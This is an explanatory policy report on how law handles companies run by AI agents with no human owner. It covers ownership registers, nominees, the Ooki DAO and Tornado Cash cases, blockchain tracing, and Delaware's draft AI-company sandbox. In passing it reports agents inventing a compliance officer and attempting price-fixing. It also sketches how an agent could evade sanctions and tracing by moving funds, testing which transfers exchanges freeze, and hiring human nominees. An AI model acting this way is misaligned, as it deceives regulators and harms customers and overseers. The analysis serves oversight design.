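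LoPucki thought prevention would take four legal changes: direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, mandatory disclosure of beneficial owners, and real-time international tracing of payments. He did not expect these changes to come soon enough.

### What the registers now hold

LoPucki was wrong about disclosure for a few years. He cited an estimate that gave an American disclosure bill a 1% chance of passing, but the Corporate Transparency Act became law in January 2021. It required most smaller companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. In March 2025, the bureau issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report their owners, except those who were American.

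Under that rule, an American company such as Marram Group reports no owner to the federal government. LoPucki found that Delaware, the most popular state for incorporation, did not ask companies to name their owners either.

The European Union has kept its beneficial ownership registers but restricted who may see them. Its rules gave the public access from 2018, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled against this in November 2022. The Irish Times' *Amendment needed following ECJ’s ruling on corporate transparency* (2023) reports that Transparency International described the ruling as "setting the fight against cross-border corruption back by years". People outside government now generally have to show a legitimate interest to see the data.

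On 3 September 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended this reasoning to shareholders. Seventeen minority shareholders of a public company had complained to Latvia's constitutional court about the publication of their data. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) held that EU law does not require disclosure of every shareholder and forbids countries to put shareholders' personal data online without conditions such as a legitimate interest.

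The court considers authorities and banks, not the general public, responsible for fighting money laundering. Knobel replies that authorities lack staff and that foreign ones often have to work out ownership for themselves, starting from the shareholders. He also cites Transparency International's 2025 finding that legitimate-interest access was not working properly in most EU countries. For a chain like Marram's, an investigator would need to know the shareholders at every layer just to establish that no person is at the top. But Knobel concedes that ownership registers work badly even in Britain, where anyone can search them free of charge, so public access is not sufficient.

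Courthouse News reported in 2026 that EU member states were still implementing the bloc's sixth anti-money-laundering directive. From July 2027, an accompanying regulation will require a company that finds no beneficial owner to declare this, justify it and identify the people who hold its senior management positions. Marram could truthfully declare that it has no beneficial owner, but it would have no senior managers to identify.

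The FATF has also tightened its standard, and since March 2022 has required countries to ensure that authorities can obtain adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) is meant to help countries do this. Better information about owners is of limited use when a company has no human owner. Knobel wants international standard-setters to look for ways to guarantee that a human is involved, and at least to stop countries from letting AI agents create and run companies alone.

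### Nominees

A nominee can satisfy nearly all of these rules. He is a real person with a passport, and the records can list him as Marram's owner, director and senior managing official. The bank then finds an owner at the ownership step of its test and has no obvious reason to go further.

The trade in nominees is much older than AI. Firms that form companies also supply nominee directors and shareholders, and Knobel's 2021 list includes people recorded as the beneficial owners of more than 100 companies each. AI could increase the number of invented nominees, and passport checks like Britain's should catch many of those, but not a real person hired by an AI agent. Andon Labs' agents have already recruited shop staff by phone, so they could probably recruit a nominee too.

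Investigators can deal with nominees effectively by interviewing them. LoPucki cites the World Bank study's finding that front men usually confess and cooperate once the police arrive, and he hoped that such interviews would expose algorithmic entities too. A confession from a drug trafficker's nominee leads police to the trafficker, but a nominee who works for an AI agent may have only an email address to give them. The police would learn that he does not run the company, which could justify closing it, but they would have nobody else to question.

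Another clue is how the supposed owner is paid. If he receives a small fixed fee and no dividends from a profitable company, he is probably not the real owner. This test is a practical use of Knobel's idea of recording who benefits, and it works best when the profits go to another human. If the agent keeps the profits in the business, the nominee looks much like a real investor who forgoes dividends so the company can grow.

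Making the named human liable, as Knobel proposes, would at least raise the price of hiring a nominee. People would ask more questions before lending their names, and a licensed professional who vouched for them could lose the licence. But those most willing to accept would often have little to lose, like the nominee at Tern Heaters, who had little money and didn't know how to stop the agent.

A regulator could test whether a company's named owner controls it by asking her to suspend the business for an hour. A nominee would have to forward the request to the AI agent running the company, but if the agent complied, the regulator would see the same result as if an owner with real control had suspended the business herself.

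## Courts and sanctions against organisations with no one in charge: Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash

In 2022 American authorities acted against two organisations, Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash, that did not have even a nominee to name in court papers. They are the nearest real precedents for a business with no human controller, because officials had to work out whom to sue, where to send the papers and what they could seize. AI ran neither of them, however. Ooki DAO was a group of people who voted on how to run a trading service, and Tornado Cash consisted mainly of fixed programs whose authors had given up the power to change them.

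Both organisations used blockchains, which are public records of transactions that many independent computers maintain. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is one that people govern through blockchain software, usually by voting with tradable tokens.

### A lawsuit in a chat box

Ooki DAO began as bZeroX, an ordinary American LLC whose software let customers trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO on the same day. The CFTC (2022) alleged that the service offered leveraged trades outside any registered exchange, did business that only registered brokers may do, and failed to check its customers' identities as the Bank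 Secrecy Act required.

The CFTC argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, roughly a club without legal paperwork, whose members were the token holders who had voted. According to the law firm Willkie, CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought the agency lacked the statutory authority. Oddly, under the CFTC's theory, a holder who voted against an illegal product would be a member and potentially liable, while one who never voted would not.

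The CFTC then had to deliver the summons and complaint to Ooki DAO. According to its motion, quoted in Techdirt's *How Do You Sue A DAO?*, the DAO had no office, no mailing address, no apparent registration in any jurisdiction, and no officers or agent who could accept the papers. Its website had a help chat box and a link to a forum where token holders discussed their votes. The CFTC asked the court for permission to deliver the papers through the chat box and post a notice in the forum at the same time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the request in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service*.

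Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, asked the judge, William Orrick, to reconsider. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022) reports that at the hearing the CFTC said it knew that some token holders lived and did business in the United States, which Orrick had not known. He ordered the CFTC to serve two of those token holders as well. The CFTC had just settled with two founders whom it described as members of the DAO, so it could probably have found someone to serve more easily than its first motion suggested.

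Orrick then upheld the original service. According to Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum* (2022), he applied a California rule that allows any method reasonably calculated to give actual notice, and rejected the objectors' argument that a stricter statute required delivery to a member. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) identifies the stricter statute as the relevant one, so specialists read the opinion differently. The difference matters for future cases because, under the stricter rule, a regulator could not serve an organisation unless it could identify at least one member.

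Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer's explanation that anyone who appeared would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable. On 8 June 2023, Judge Orrick entered a default judgment. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it permanently from trading and registration, and held that a DAO is a "person" that can break the Commodity Exchange Act. The CFTC (2023) called this a "sweeping victory" and a precedent. It is a fairly weak precedent because no defendant contested the case, although the outside groups filed briefs.

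The penalty was difficult to collect. Fintech and Digital Assets' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023) raises the questions of who would tell the CFTC that payment was coming and how the DAO would turn its assets into funds that could pay a fine. Token holders would presumably have to vote to release the money. But under the CFTC's theory, voting made them members, so voting to pay the penalty could make them liable for it. The CFTC had also said it did not intend to enforce the judgment against people who were absent from the case. It doesn't seem to have announced any payment.

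The order to close the website was more practical because it also applied to any firm that provided the site's hosting or domain name, and such firms can be found and penalised. A host that obeys such an order removes the site for everyone, whereas Ofcom's blocking orders work only within Britain. However, the trading programs were stored on blockchains, where no hosting company could delete them.

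### Token holders as partners

Private claimants have had less reason than the CFTC to spare absent members. Proskauer, another law firm, notes that a court had already treated a DAO as a general partnership in a negligence case. In that case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users sued Ooki DAO under its earlier name, along with its founders and two investors. A hacker had tricked one of the DAO's developers into giving up access keys and stolen about $55 million, including some $1.7 million from these users. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego held that the users had plausibly alleged a general partnership among the token holders.

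A general partnership can arise without registration whenever two or more persons carry on a business together for profit, and each partner is personally liable for all of its debts. A holder with 1% of the tokens could in principle be liable for the full amount, which is much harsher than the proportional liability Knobel proposes.

A San Francisco judge reached the same conclusion in November 2024 in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a case brought by an investor who had lost money on the DAO's tokens. He let the case proceed against three investment firms as possible partners and dismissed a fourth because the investor had said too little about its part in running the DAO. Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so neither settled whether anyone had to pay.

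Partnership liability gives victims a reason to search for the richest token holder, and professional investors are fairly easy to find. It would help them much less against an AI-run business. If an AI agent held all the tokens, there would not be two persons to form a partnership. If it had sold a few tokens to strangers, they might owe the debts of a business they could not influence.

### A service that nobody could switch off

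Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the court opinion that later decided its legal status, explains how it works. Tornado Cash uses the Ethereum blockchain, where anyone can see the amount of a payment and the addresses of its sender and recipient. To hide the link between sender and recipient, a user sends a fixed sum, say 100 ether, to a program that holds a pool of identical deposits. She receives a secret key, which she later presents from a new address, and the program pays 100 ether to that address. An observer can see money enter and leave the pool but can't tell which deposit matches which withdrawal.

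Matching a withdrawal to its deposit is obvious with one user, a guess with five, and close to hopeless with thousands. But a withdrawal costs a small amount of ether, and a user who sent that amount to her new address from her old one would recreate the link she had used Tornado Cash to remove. The developers therefore added optional "relayers", third parties who pay the fee and deduct it from the withdrawal.

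The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them money or instructions. Whoever manages a mutable smart contract can change or disconnect it. At first the developers could update the pools, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. This made at least twenty contracts immutable, so no one could alter or remove them. The developers then announced a DAO, whose token holders could vote on new projects and optional features but had no power over the pools.

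On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers economic sanctions for the US Treasury, put Tornado Cash on its list of blocked persons. The entry covered the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. In November OFAC replaced it with one that listed 53 addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO. OFAC said the service had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers allegedly stole, according to WorldECR (2025). The $7 billion is probably all the money that had passed through the pools. Willett reports that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had links to laundering, and one of the users who challenged the sanctions had wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers learning his name.

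The analytics firm Chainalysis found that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the thirty days after the designation. Nobody had altered the pools, and the fall came from people and companies that feared American penalties, such as the issuer of a dollar-linked cryptocurrency that froze coins held at the listed addresses. The North Korean hackers whom the sanctions targeted had less to fear. Willett notes that they could still withdraw their money, and in March 2024 Elliptic, another analytics firm, reported that they were using Tornado Cash again after a period with other mixers. The 68% drop may therefore overstate the effect on the users OFAC most wanted to stop.

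The sanctions on Tornado Cash could also catch people who never chose to use it. Nobody can refuse a payment on Ethereum, so a prankster could send a stranger a little ether through Tornado Cash and leave the recipient in possible breach of sanctions.

### Why the pools were not property

Six users sued the Treasury and lost in the trial court, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in November 2024. OFAC's power comes largely from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the president to block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Judge Willett's opinion depended on the meaning of "property".

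He reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that an owner can normally keep other people from using it. Nobody can keep anyone from using the pools, so he concluded that they cannot be owned.

The Treasury pointed to OFAC's own regulations, which count "contracts" and "services" as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and an immutable smart contract has a user on one side and only code on the other. The trial court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He also cited a dictionary definition of "service" that requires human effort, and concluded that the pools were tools people could use to provide a service.

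The Treasury's best remaining argument was that Tornado Cash profited from the pools and so had an interest in them, much as someone has an interest in a patent. Willett found no evidence that the designated entity received any fees. Some relayers and token holders earned money, but through separate, mutable contracts.

The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change, and it leaves open whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that OFAC can list. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) identifies the distinction between mutable and immutable contracts as the critical one for developers. This creates an awkward incentive, because the surest way to put a program beyond sanctions is to prevent anyone, including its developers, from ever correcting it. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" and left them to Congress.

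OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, and the Treasury informed the trial court in a *Notice* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2025). According to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, the Treasury cited a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise. It also argued that the case was now moot. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* reports that the users accused the Treasury of trying to escape a judgment. In April the trial judge sided with the users and barred the Treasury from enforcing the old designation.

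OFAC (2025) lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash but kept them on one individual. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* identifies him as Roman Semenov, one of the developers. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning does not apply to him because he can own property.

### Prosecuting the developers

Prosecutors also pursued Tornado Cash's developers. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the first designation. A court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He left custody under electronic monitoring in February 2025 to prepare his appeal. American prosecutors charged Semenov and a third developer, Roman Storm.

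In 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. It could not agree on two other charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (verdict form, *United States of America v. Roman Storm*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). He faces up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group that supports him.

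Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm has asked the judge to set his conviction aside for lack of evidence, and prosecutors want to try him again on the two undecided charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge has postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027 because Storm's request is still pending.

Prosecutors can charge Storm even though an appeals court has called the software uncontrollable, because he and his colleagues kept more than the pools. They also had a website, which most users needed, and a registry of relayers that developers could still change. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that, on the sanctions charge, prosecutors say he kept operating Tornado Cash after August 2022. Their case is easier to defend where it concerns things he could have switched off. It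 is much harder to say what he should have done about the pools after 2020, apart from not making them immutable in the first place.

### From an address to a name

Storm worked under his own name, so investigators did not need a blockchain to find him. An operator who hides is harder to find. A blockchain lists every payment, but by address rather than by name, and one user can have hundreds of addresses. Tracing firms therefore try to group the addresses that share an owner, then look for one that somebody has already tied to a name.

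The best public account of the method comes from the trial of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a bitcoin mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Chainalysis's software used three rules to group addresses by owner. The first is that addresses funding the same bitcoin payment probably belong to the same owner, because the payer needs the private key to each. According to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), the second rule looks for behaviour patterns peculiar to one entity, and the third uses outside information such as leaked data, court documents and exchange records. The first rule is of little use on Ethereum, where a payment normally comes from one account, so investigators there depend more on behaviour and outside records.

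Suppose a web shop that accepts only cryptocurrency sells fake medicine. An investigator buys a packet and learns one of the shop's payment addresses. She traces the money through six more addresses to an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. In most large economies an exchange must verify its customers' identities (KYC checks), so a court order gets her the account holder's passport. Without the exchange's records, she could trace the money but not identify who might own it.

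If the passport belongs to a nominee, the investigator has made little progress. If the shop never uses a regulated exchange, because it pays its suppliers and server bills in cryptocurrency, she has a detailed record of its payments but no names. A mixer would also leave gaps in that record.

Sterlingov's lawyers argued that nobody had peer-reviewed the grouping rules. The trial judge, Randolph Moss, disagreed and called the software "highly reliable—and, if anything, conservative". Fortune (2024) found some of his reasoning circular, since he relied partly on how many law enforcement agencies already use it. An appeals court has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. That finding is probably fair for a case with other evidence against the defendant, but wide use by police is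 much weaker evidence of accuracy than a published error rate.

The government wanted to keep some details of the rules secret. It said that people who knew what behaviour would stop Chainalysis from grouping an address "could readily adjust their conduct to evade detection", as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

### Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

Some governments have tried to get DAOs to register by offering their members protection from the partnership rulings. Wyoming was the first, with a law that took effect in July 2021 and lets a DAO form an LLC, so that members risk only what they put in. In return, the DAO must have a registered agent in the state and disclose the public identifier of any smart contract it uses to run itself. The filing therefore gives investigators a blockchain address to start from, which an ordinary Delaware filing does not.

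Wyoming requires a DAO to disclose where its software is, but not to publish its members' names. The person who files the papers need not be a member either, so the filing may not show who is behind the organisation.

Wyoming also accepts a DAO only if someone can update its smart contracts, so a DAO that followed the law could not rely on the immutability that protected Tornado Cash's pools from sanctions. A DAO dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. That rule removes abandoned organisations, but it would not remove one whose AI agent kept trading after the last human had left. In 2024 Wyoming added a separate form for nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members. An agent could appear to meet that minimum by creating a hundred wallets in a few seconds, so somebody would have to check that different people held them.

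The Marshall Islands passed its own DAO law in 2022 and has since added identification requirements. A DAO must identify anyone who holds 25% or more of its governance rights, and at least one real person must pass identity checks. This closely resembles the FATF test and has the same gaps. If five wallets hold 20% each, nobody reaches the threshold, and the one person who passes the identity checks may be a nominee. Hoel and Aguirre also set their scenario of thousands of AI-run companies in the Marshall Islands. Argentina's bill for automated companies would add another DAO form.

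Registration of this kind is voluntary, and it appeals most to DAOs whose members worry about being sued. According to the CFTC, Ooki DAO's founders chose the DAO structure to operate "without legal accountability", so they would have had little interest in a legal form that comes with an address for court papers.

### When the target can move

OFAC would have an easier legal case for blocking Tern Heaters than it had with Tornado Cash, in the version of the example where Tern's founder has died and an AI agent holds the takings in cryptocurrency. This assumes that Tern has a Marshall Islands charter, since the 1977 act concerns foreign interests. Tern's coins are ordinary property, because whoever has the key can spend them and keep everyone else out. They belong to the company while its charter lasts.

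If, as Willett's opinion suggests, a "service" requires human effort, the work that an AI agent does for customers might not count as one. A firm that sold only that work could then argue that OFAC had no service to block. A court might well reject this, since Willett was describing code that does nothing until a user sends it money or a key, but nobody has tested the argument on software that finds its own customers.

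In practice, Tern would be much harder to block than Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash's pools had fixed addresses, so any exchange in the world could check payments against OFAC's list, and the list was still accurate years later. An agent could move its money to a new address within a minute of reading the announcement and reopen the shop under another name. OFAC took three months to revise its first entry for Tornado Cash, even though Tornado Cash had not moved.

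An agent that can adapt also weakens tracing. Without seeing Chainalysis's secret rules, it could send small sums to an exchange by different routes, note which sums the exchange froze, and then use the other routes. But a thousand copies of one agent might share habits, such as paying bills at the same hour or splitting sums in the same way, which investigators could use to group their addresses. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

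In other ways an agent is an easier target than fixed code. Tornado Cash's pools run for as long as Ethereum does, and their users pay for each transaction. Tern's agent has to keep paying for servers and probably a commercial AI model. An order like the one against Ooki DAO's web hosts could reach those suppliers, although the agent would look for new ones.

An agent can also obey a court order, whereas nobody could instruct the Tornado Cash pools to refuse North Korean money. A judge could have an order to withdraw the heater typed into Tern's chat box, and the agent would read it at once. It is doubtful that this would count as notice, because Judge Orrick accepted the chat box as a way of reaching the people behind Ooki DAO, and Tern has no people behind it. Whether the agent would comply depends on its training and any instructions the founder left.

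When American authorities found the organisations themselves hard to punish, they could turn to the people who had set them up. That option is not available for Tern, whose founder is dead.

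## Delaware's draft law for AI-managed companies

Nobody could answer for Tern Heaters after its founder died. A draft bill in Delaware tries to prevent this by creating a type of company for AI-run businesses, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage each AIC, and a single owner, called the member, would have to fund it. At first, AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary programme in which a state relaxes some rules for a few firms and monitors them.

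According to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025), the governor signed a resolution on 23 July 2025 requiring the state's AI Commission to design a sandbox with the Secretary of State. The resolution did not create the sandbox, which Delaware News (2025) noted "requires actual legislation to become reality". In December the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee chaired by Patrick Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur, was working towards a bill. The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dates from 2 June 2026 and has one chapter on the sandbox and another on the company form.

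### Getting into the sandbox

Suppose Dunlin Supply LLC, an invented Delaware company, wants an AI agent to sell gaskets for commercial coffee machines. It must first apply to a Sandbox Committee with ten voting members. The Secretary of State chairs the committee, and the attorney general and the chief justice of the state Supreme Court also have seats. The governor and the Secretary appoint six of the members and can remove them at any time. An application needs six votes for approval.

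Dunlin has to name a contact person, disclose past convictions and investigations of the firm and its key staff, describe the risks to customers and the public, and explain how it would wind down the test. It also lists every Delaware rule it wants the committee to waive. A state agency can refuse to waive a rule it enforces, and criminal and consumer protection laws apply whatever the committee decides.

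Dunlin must also swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its AI agent. This may be the draft's most useful provision, because Delaware would hold a sworn statement about every AIC, while no register records who can stop Andon Labs' agents. But the statement would come from a company and need not identify the person who can shut the agent down, and the draft doesn't require anyone to test that the shutdown works.

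The Secretary's office has ten working days to review the application. The committee normally decides within 30 days of the filing but can take longer. Thirty days seems short for judging whether an agent is safe to leave in charge of a company. Nobody can appeal against the decision. If the committee approves, Dunlin Supply forms Dunlin Gaskets AIC, receives a registration number for it, and has up to 24 months to complete the test.

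An AIC in the sandbox may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. This makes the sandbox narrower than most coverage suggests. Dunlin Gaskets could sell to a company that owns cafés but not to someone who makes coffee at home. An AIC also could not run Andon Market, where members of the public buy candles.

### Could the public find a human?

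The certificate that creates an AIC is public. It names the AIC, its member and its registered agent, gives the address of its registered office, describes its purpose in reasonable detail, and states that an AI agent manages it. The AIC's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, so a customer would learn more from it than from a name like Nolan Drawing Office.

But the member of Dunlin Gaskets is another company, Dunlin Supply LLC. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) describes the member as a person or an entity, and the chapter on the company form allows both. The sandbox chapter, which takes priority over it, accepts applications only from entities organised in Delaware. A member of the public who wanted to know who is behind Dunlin Gaskets would therefore have to look up Dunlin Supply, and Delaware does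 not require an LLC to name its owners.

A human name might appear anyway, because every filing must identify its signer. But a lawyer or clerk can sign for the member, so the name may lead only to someone who handles paperwork.

One AIC cannot be the member of another, which blocks the simplest chain of AI-run companies. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member, and its operating agreement could commit it to follow an AI agent's decisions. The chain of control would then end in software, much as at Marram Lamps, even though the certificate listed a valid member. The academic paper *How to Count AIs* instead proposes the A-corp, which would tie each AI-run company to a human owner.

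The registered agent knows more about an AIC than the public does. The AIC must give it the name, postal address, email address and telephone number of a "member representative", a living person who may act for the member, along with instructions for sending notices to the AI agent. The registered agent must be told of any changes to these details within five days. By accepting the post, the representative agrees that Delaware courts can hear cases against them about the AIC's business. But the representative doesn't need to control anything, so a nominee could serve.

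The draft is stricter about registered agents than Delaware's general law. An AIC's registered agent must already act for more than 50 entities that are not AICs, keep a staffed office in the state, and follow any identity-checking rules that the Secretary of State sets, so Dunlin could not create its own. However, an agent with thousands of clients may not look closely at one of them.

Delaware officials could probably find a human connected to an AIC, since they hold its application and can ask for more information. The public probably could not, because the draft exempts the records that applicants and participants submit from the state's Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It is unclear whether the public could read the committee's approval order, which lists the rules an AIC need not follow, since the order is arguably not one of the exempt records.

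### Signed records and presumed intent

Once Dunlin Gaskets is trading, its AI agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes, and Dunlin Supply must do the same for its own actions. Dunlin Supply must keep the business's records, including all the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the business leaves the sandbox. If the agent doubled its prices an hour after a message from Dunlin's director, an investigator could see both the message and the decision.

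The signed records are reliable only if the agent writing them is honest, and one of Andon Labs' agents invented a compliance officer. The agent's inputs and outputs are better evidence because ordinary software can store them without relying on the agent's account, but the draft does not require an outside party to hold a copy. If several copies of the agent share one key, a signature also may not show which of them acted.

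The draft also makes it easier to prove what an AIC knew and intended. It presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen.

Suppose a café company emails Dunlin Gaskets to report that a gasket has melted, and the agent goes on selling the same model. Under the presumption, the café company's lawyer would not have to search millions of lines of reasoning for evidence that the agent understood the email. But if the agent's training data included a paper showing that this type of rubber fails at high temperatures, the AIC might be presumed to know that too, even though a human manager does not normally have to answer for everything she has read.

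The benefit to victims is less clear. The draft sets no test for rebutting the presumptions, and a British court would not have to apply them. More importantly, the presumptions do not cover the member. A claimant could quite easily prove that Dunlin Gaskets knew about the rubber, but the company may not have enough money to pay.

### The capital test

To deal with that problem, the draft requires the member to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The AIC must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and pay its debts on time. It must also pass two numerical tests:

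- total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital
- cash and cash equivalents ≥ minimum capital

Liabilities include contingent ones, such as a claim that the AIC might lose. Cash equivalents are safe investments that the AIC can sell quickly, with original maturities of three months or less. The draft gives no figure for the minimum capital, which the Secretary of State sets.

Suppose the Secretary sets the minimum at $250,000 and Dunlin Gaskets has liabilities of $400,000. The company then needs more than $650,000 in assets, including at least $250,000 in cash or cash equivalents. The table shows how the company fares over a bad month, counting the customer's claim at full value.

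| Event | Liabilities | Total assets | Cash | Assets must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the month | $400,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $650,000 | Passes |
| The agent spends $80,000 of cash on stock | $400,000 | $700,000 | $220,000 | $650,000 | Fails: cash is $30,000 short |
| Dunlin Supply adds $30,000 in cash | $400,000 | $730,000 | $250,000 | $650,000 | Passes |
| A customer claims $100,000 for a flooded kitchen | $500,000 | $730,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 | Fails: assets need to rise by just over $20,000 |

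An ordinary purchase of stock made the company break the cash rule, although it was no poorer than before. Because an agent can place an order at any hour, Dunlin Supply would need to check the figures continually or limit what the agent can spend. The rule does ensure that some of the company's wealth is in a form creditors can use, but it doesn't require the money to stay in Delaware or in an account that a Delaware court could freeze.

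Under the test, Dunlin Gaskets also may not pay its member, Dunlin Supply, an amount that would leave Dunlin Gaskets below the required level. A member that knowingly accepts such a payment must return the excess.

### When the member has to pay

Dunlin Supply does not normally owe Dunlin Gaskets' debts. A claimant also cannot make the member pay merely by arguing that the AIC was its instrument or agent, unless the AIC was inadequately capitalised at the time of the harm.

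Even when the AIC has enough capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft's loose definition of "willful" includes cases where the member should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member is also liable if it caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. A member can read all of the AIC's records, so it might struggle to argue that it could not have known.

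The word "used" may not cover lawbreaking that no member asked for. Suppose the agent fixes prices with a rival's agent, as models tried to do in Andon Labs' simulation, and nobody at Dunlin Supply asked for it. Dunlin Supply probably hasn't "used" the AIC to break the law. A claimant would probably do better under a separate provision that preserves liability for a member's own conduct. She could argue, for example, that Dunlin Supply carelessly chose an agent with a record of price-fixing.

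The draft's capital duty may also conflict with its liability shield. If the customer's claim were for $3 million instead of $100,000, Dunlin Gaskets' liabilities would rise to $3.4 million. It would need assets above $3.65 million but has $730,000. The draft obliges the member to add capital "as necessary" and lets a creditor enforce that duty. Read literally, this would make Dunlin Supply contribute just over $2.92 million, nearly the whole claim. But the draft also protects members from paying an AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which provision prevails, and the shield would be worth much less if the capital duty did.

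Victims might recover little even if the duty to contribute prevailed. Dunlin Supply must show that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the continuing duty concerns only the AIC's capital. Dunlin Supply's owners could later move its money elsewhere, and their own liability is limited.

Insurance could fill some of the gap, but the draft allows an AIC to buy it without requiring it. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, by a specialist in liability insurance for directors and officers, suggests the AIC may be an entirely new challenge for that industry.

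### A customer in Leeds

A Leeds company with six cafés orders $9,000 worth of gaskets from Dunlin Gaskets, and they leak. It is unclear whether the draft would let Dunlin, as an AIC, make this sale. The sandbox offers "limited access to the market in this State", and another provision lets the committee agree with foreign regulators that participants may operate abroad. Together these provisions suggest that foreign sales need such an agreement, but the draft does not clearly forbid sales without one.

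If the sale is allowed, the café company starts with much better information than the woman who bought a heater from Tern. Before dealing with the café company, Dunlin Gaskets must give it Dunlin Supply's name and contact details, the registration number, the test's end date, and where to complain. It must also disclose that Delaware does not endorse the business and that the liability shield applies.

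The draft law treats a buyer who orders after receiving this notice as having consented to Delaware's jurisdiction. Only the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, may hear a dispute about the sale. Hiring a Delaware lawyer could easily cost more than the gaskets. The café company could still sue in a British court, which would apply its own rules on whether a notice and a purchase amount to consent. Even if it won, it would have to collect from a seller whose money might be in the United States.

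The draft also presumes that customers know what is in an AIC's public filings. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, explains that an agent's contract binds a company under Delaware law only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. So if the agent sold the café company a used coffee machine, Dunlin could argue that the buyer should have known from the certificate that the business sold only gaskets.

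The consent binds the buyer but not British regulators, who could still enforce British law. They could also ask Delaware for the AIC's records, which the draft lets officials share with a representative of a foreign country who has supervisory authority over the participant's activities. This could help civil regulators, who often cannot use mutual legal assistance. But Delaware may refuse, and it is unclear whether a trading standards officer from an English council would count as a representative of a country.

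The committee could also sign standing agreements with foreign regulators. The agreements might set out how to request records, although the draft doesn't require that. They could also let firms approved elsewhere join Delaware's sandbox, but Delaware would then depend partly on how carefully the other country had checked those firms.

A foreign regulator would have more trouble getting Delaware to stop the business. The Secretary of State can suspend a participant for breaking the draft's own rules, for unfair or deceptive practices, for crimes under Delaware or federal law, or for harming the state or its residents. These grounds do not include breaking British law, and a café company in Leeds is not a Delaware resident. The Secretary would need another ground, perhaps that the AIC had deceived its customers.

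### Suspension, sale and closure

When a listed ground does apply, the Secretary can immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved, and needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the participant is about to break the rules. Dunlin could appeal to the committee but not to a court. Delaware would still depend on Dunlin Supply to switch off the agent, because the state could not do so itself.

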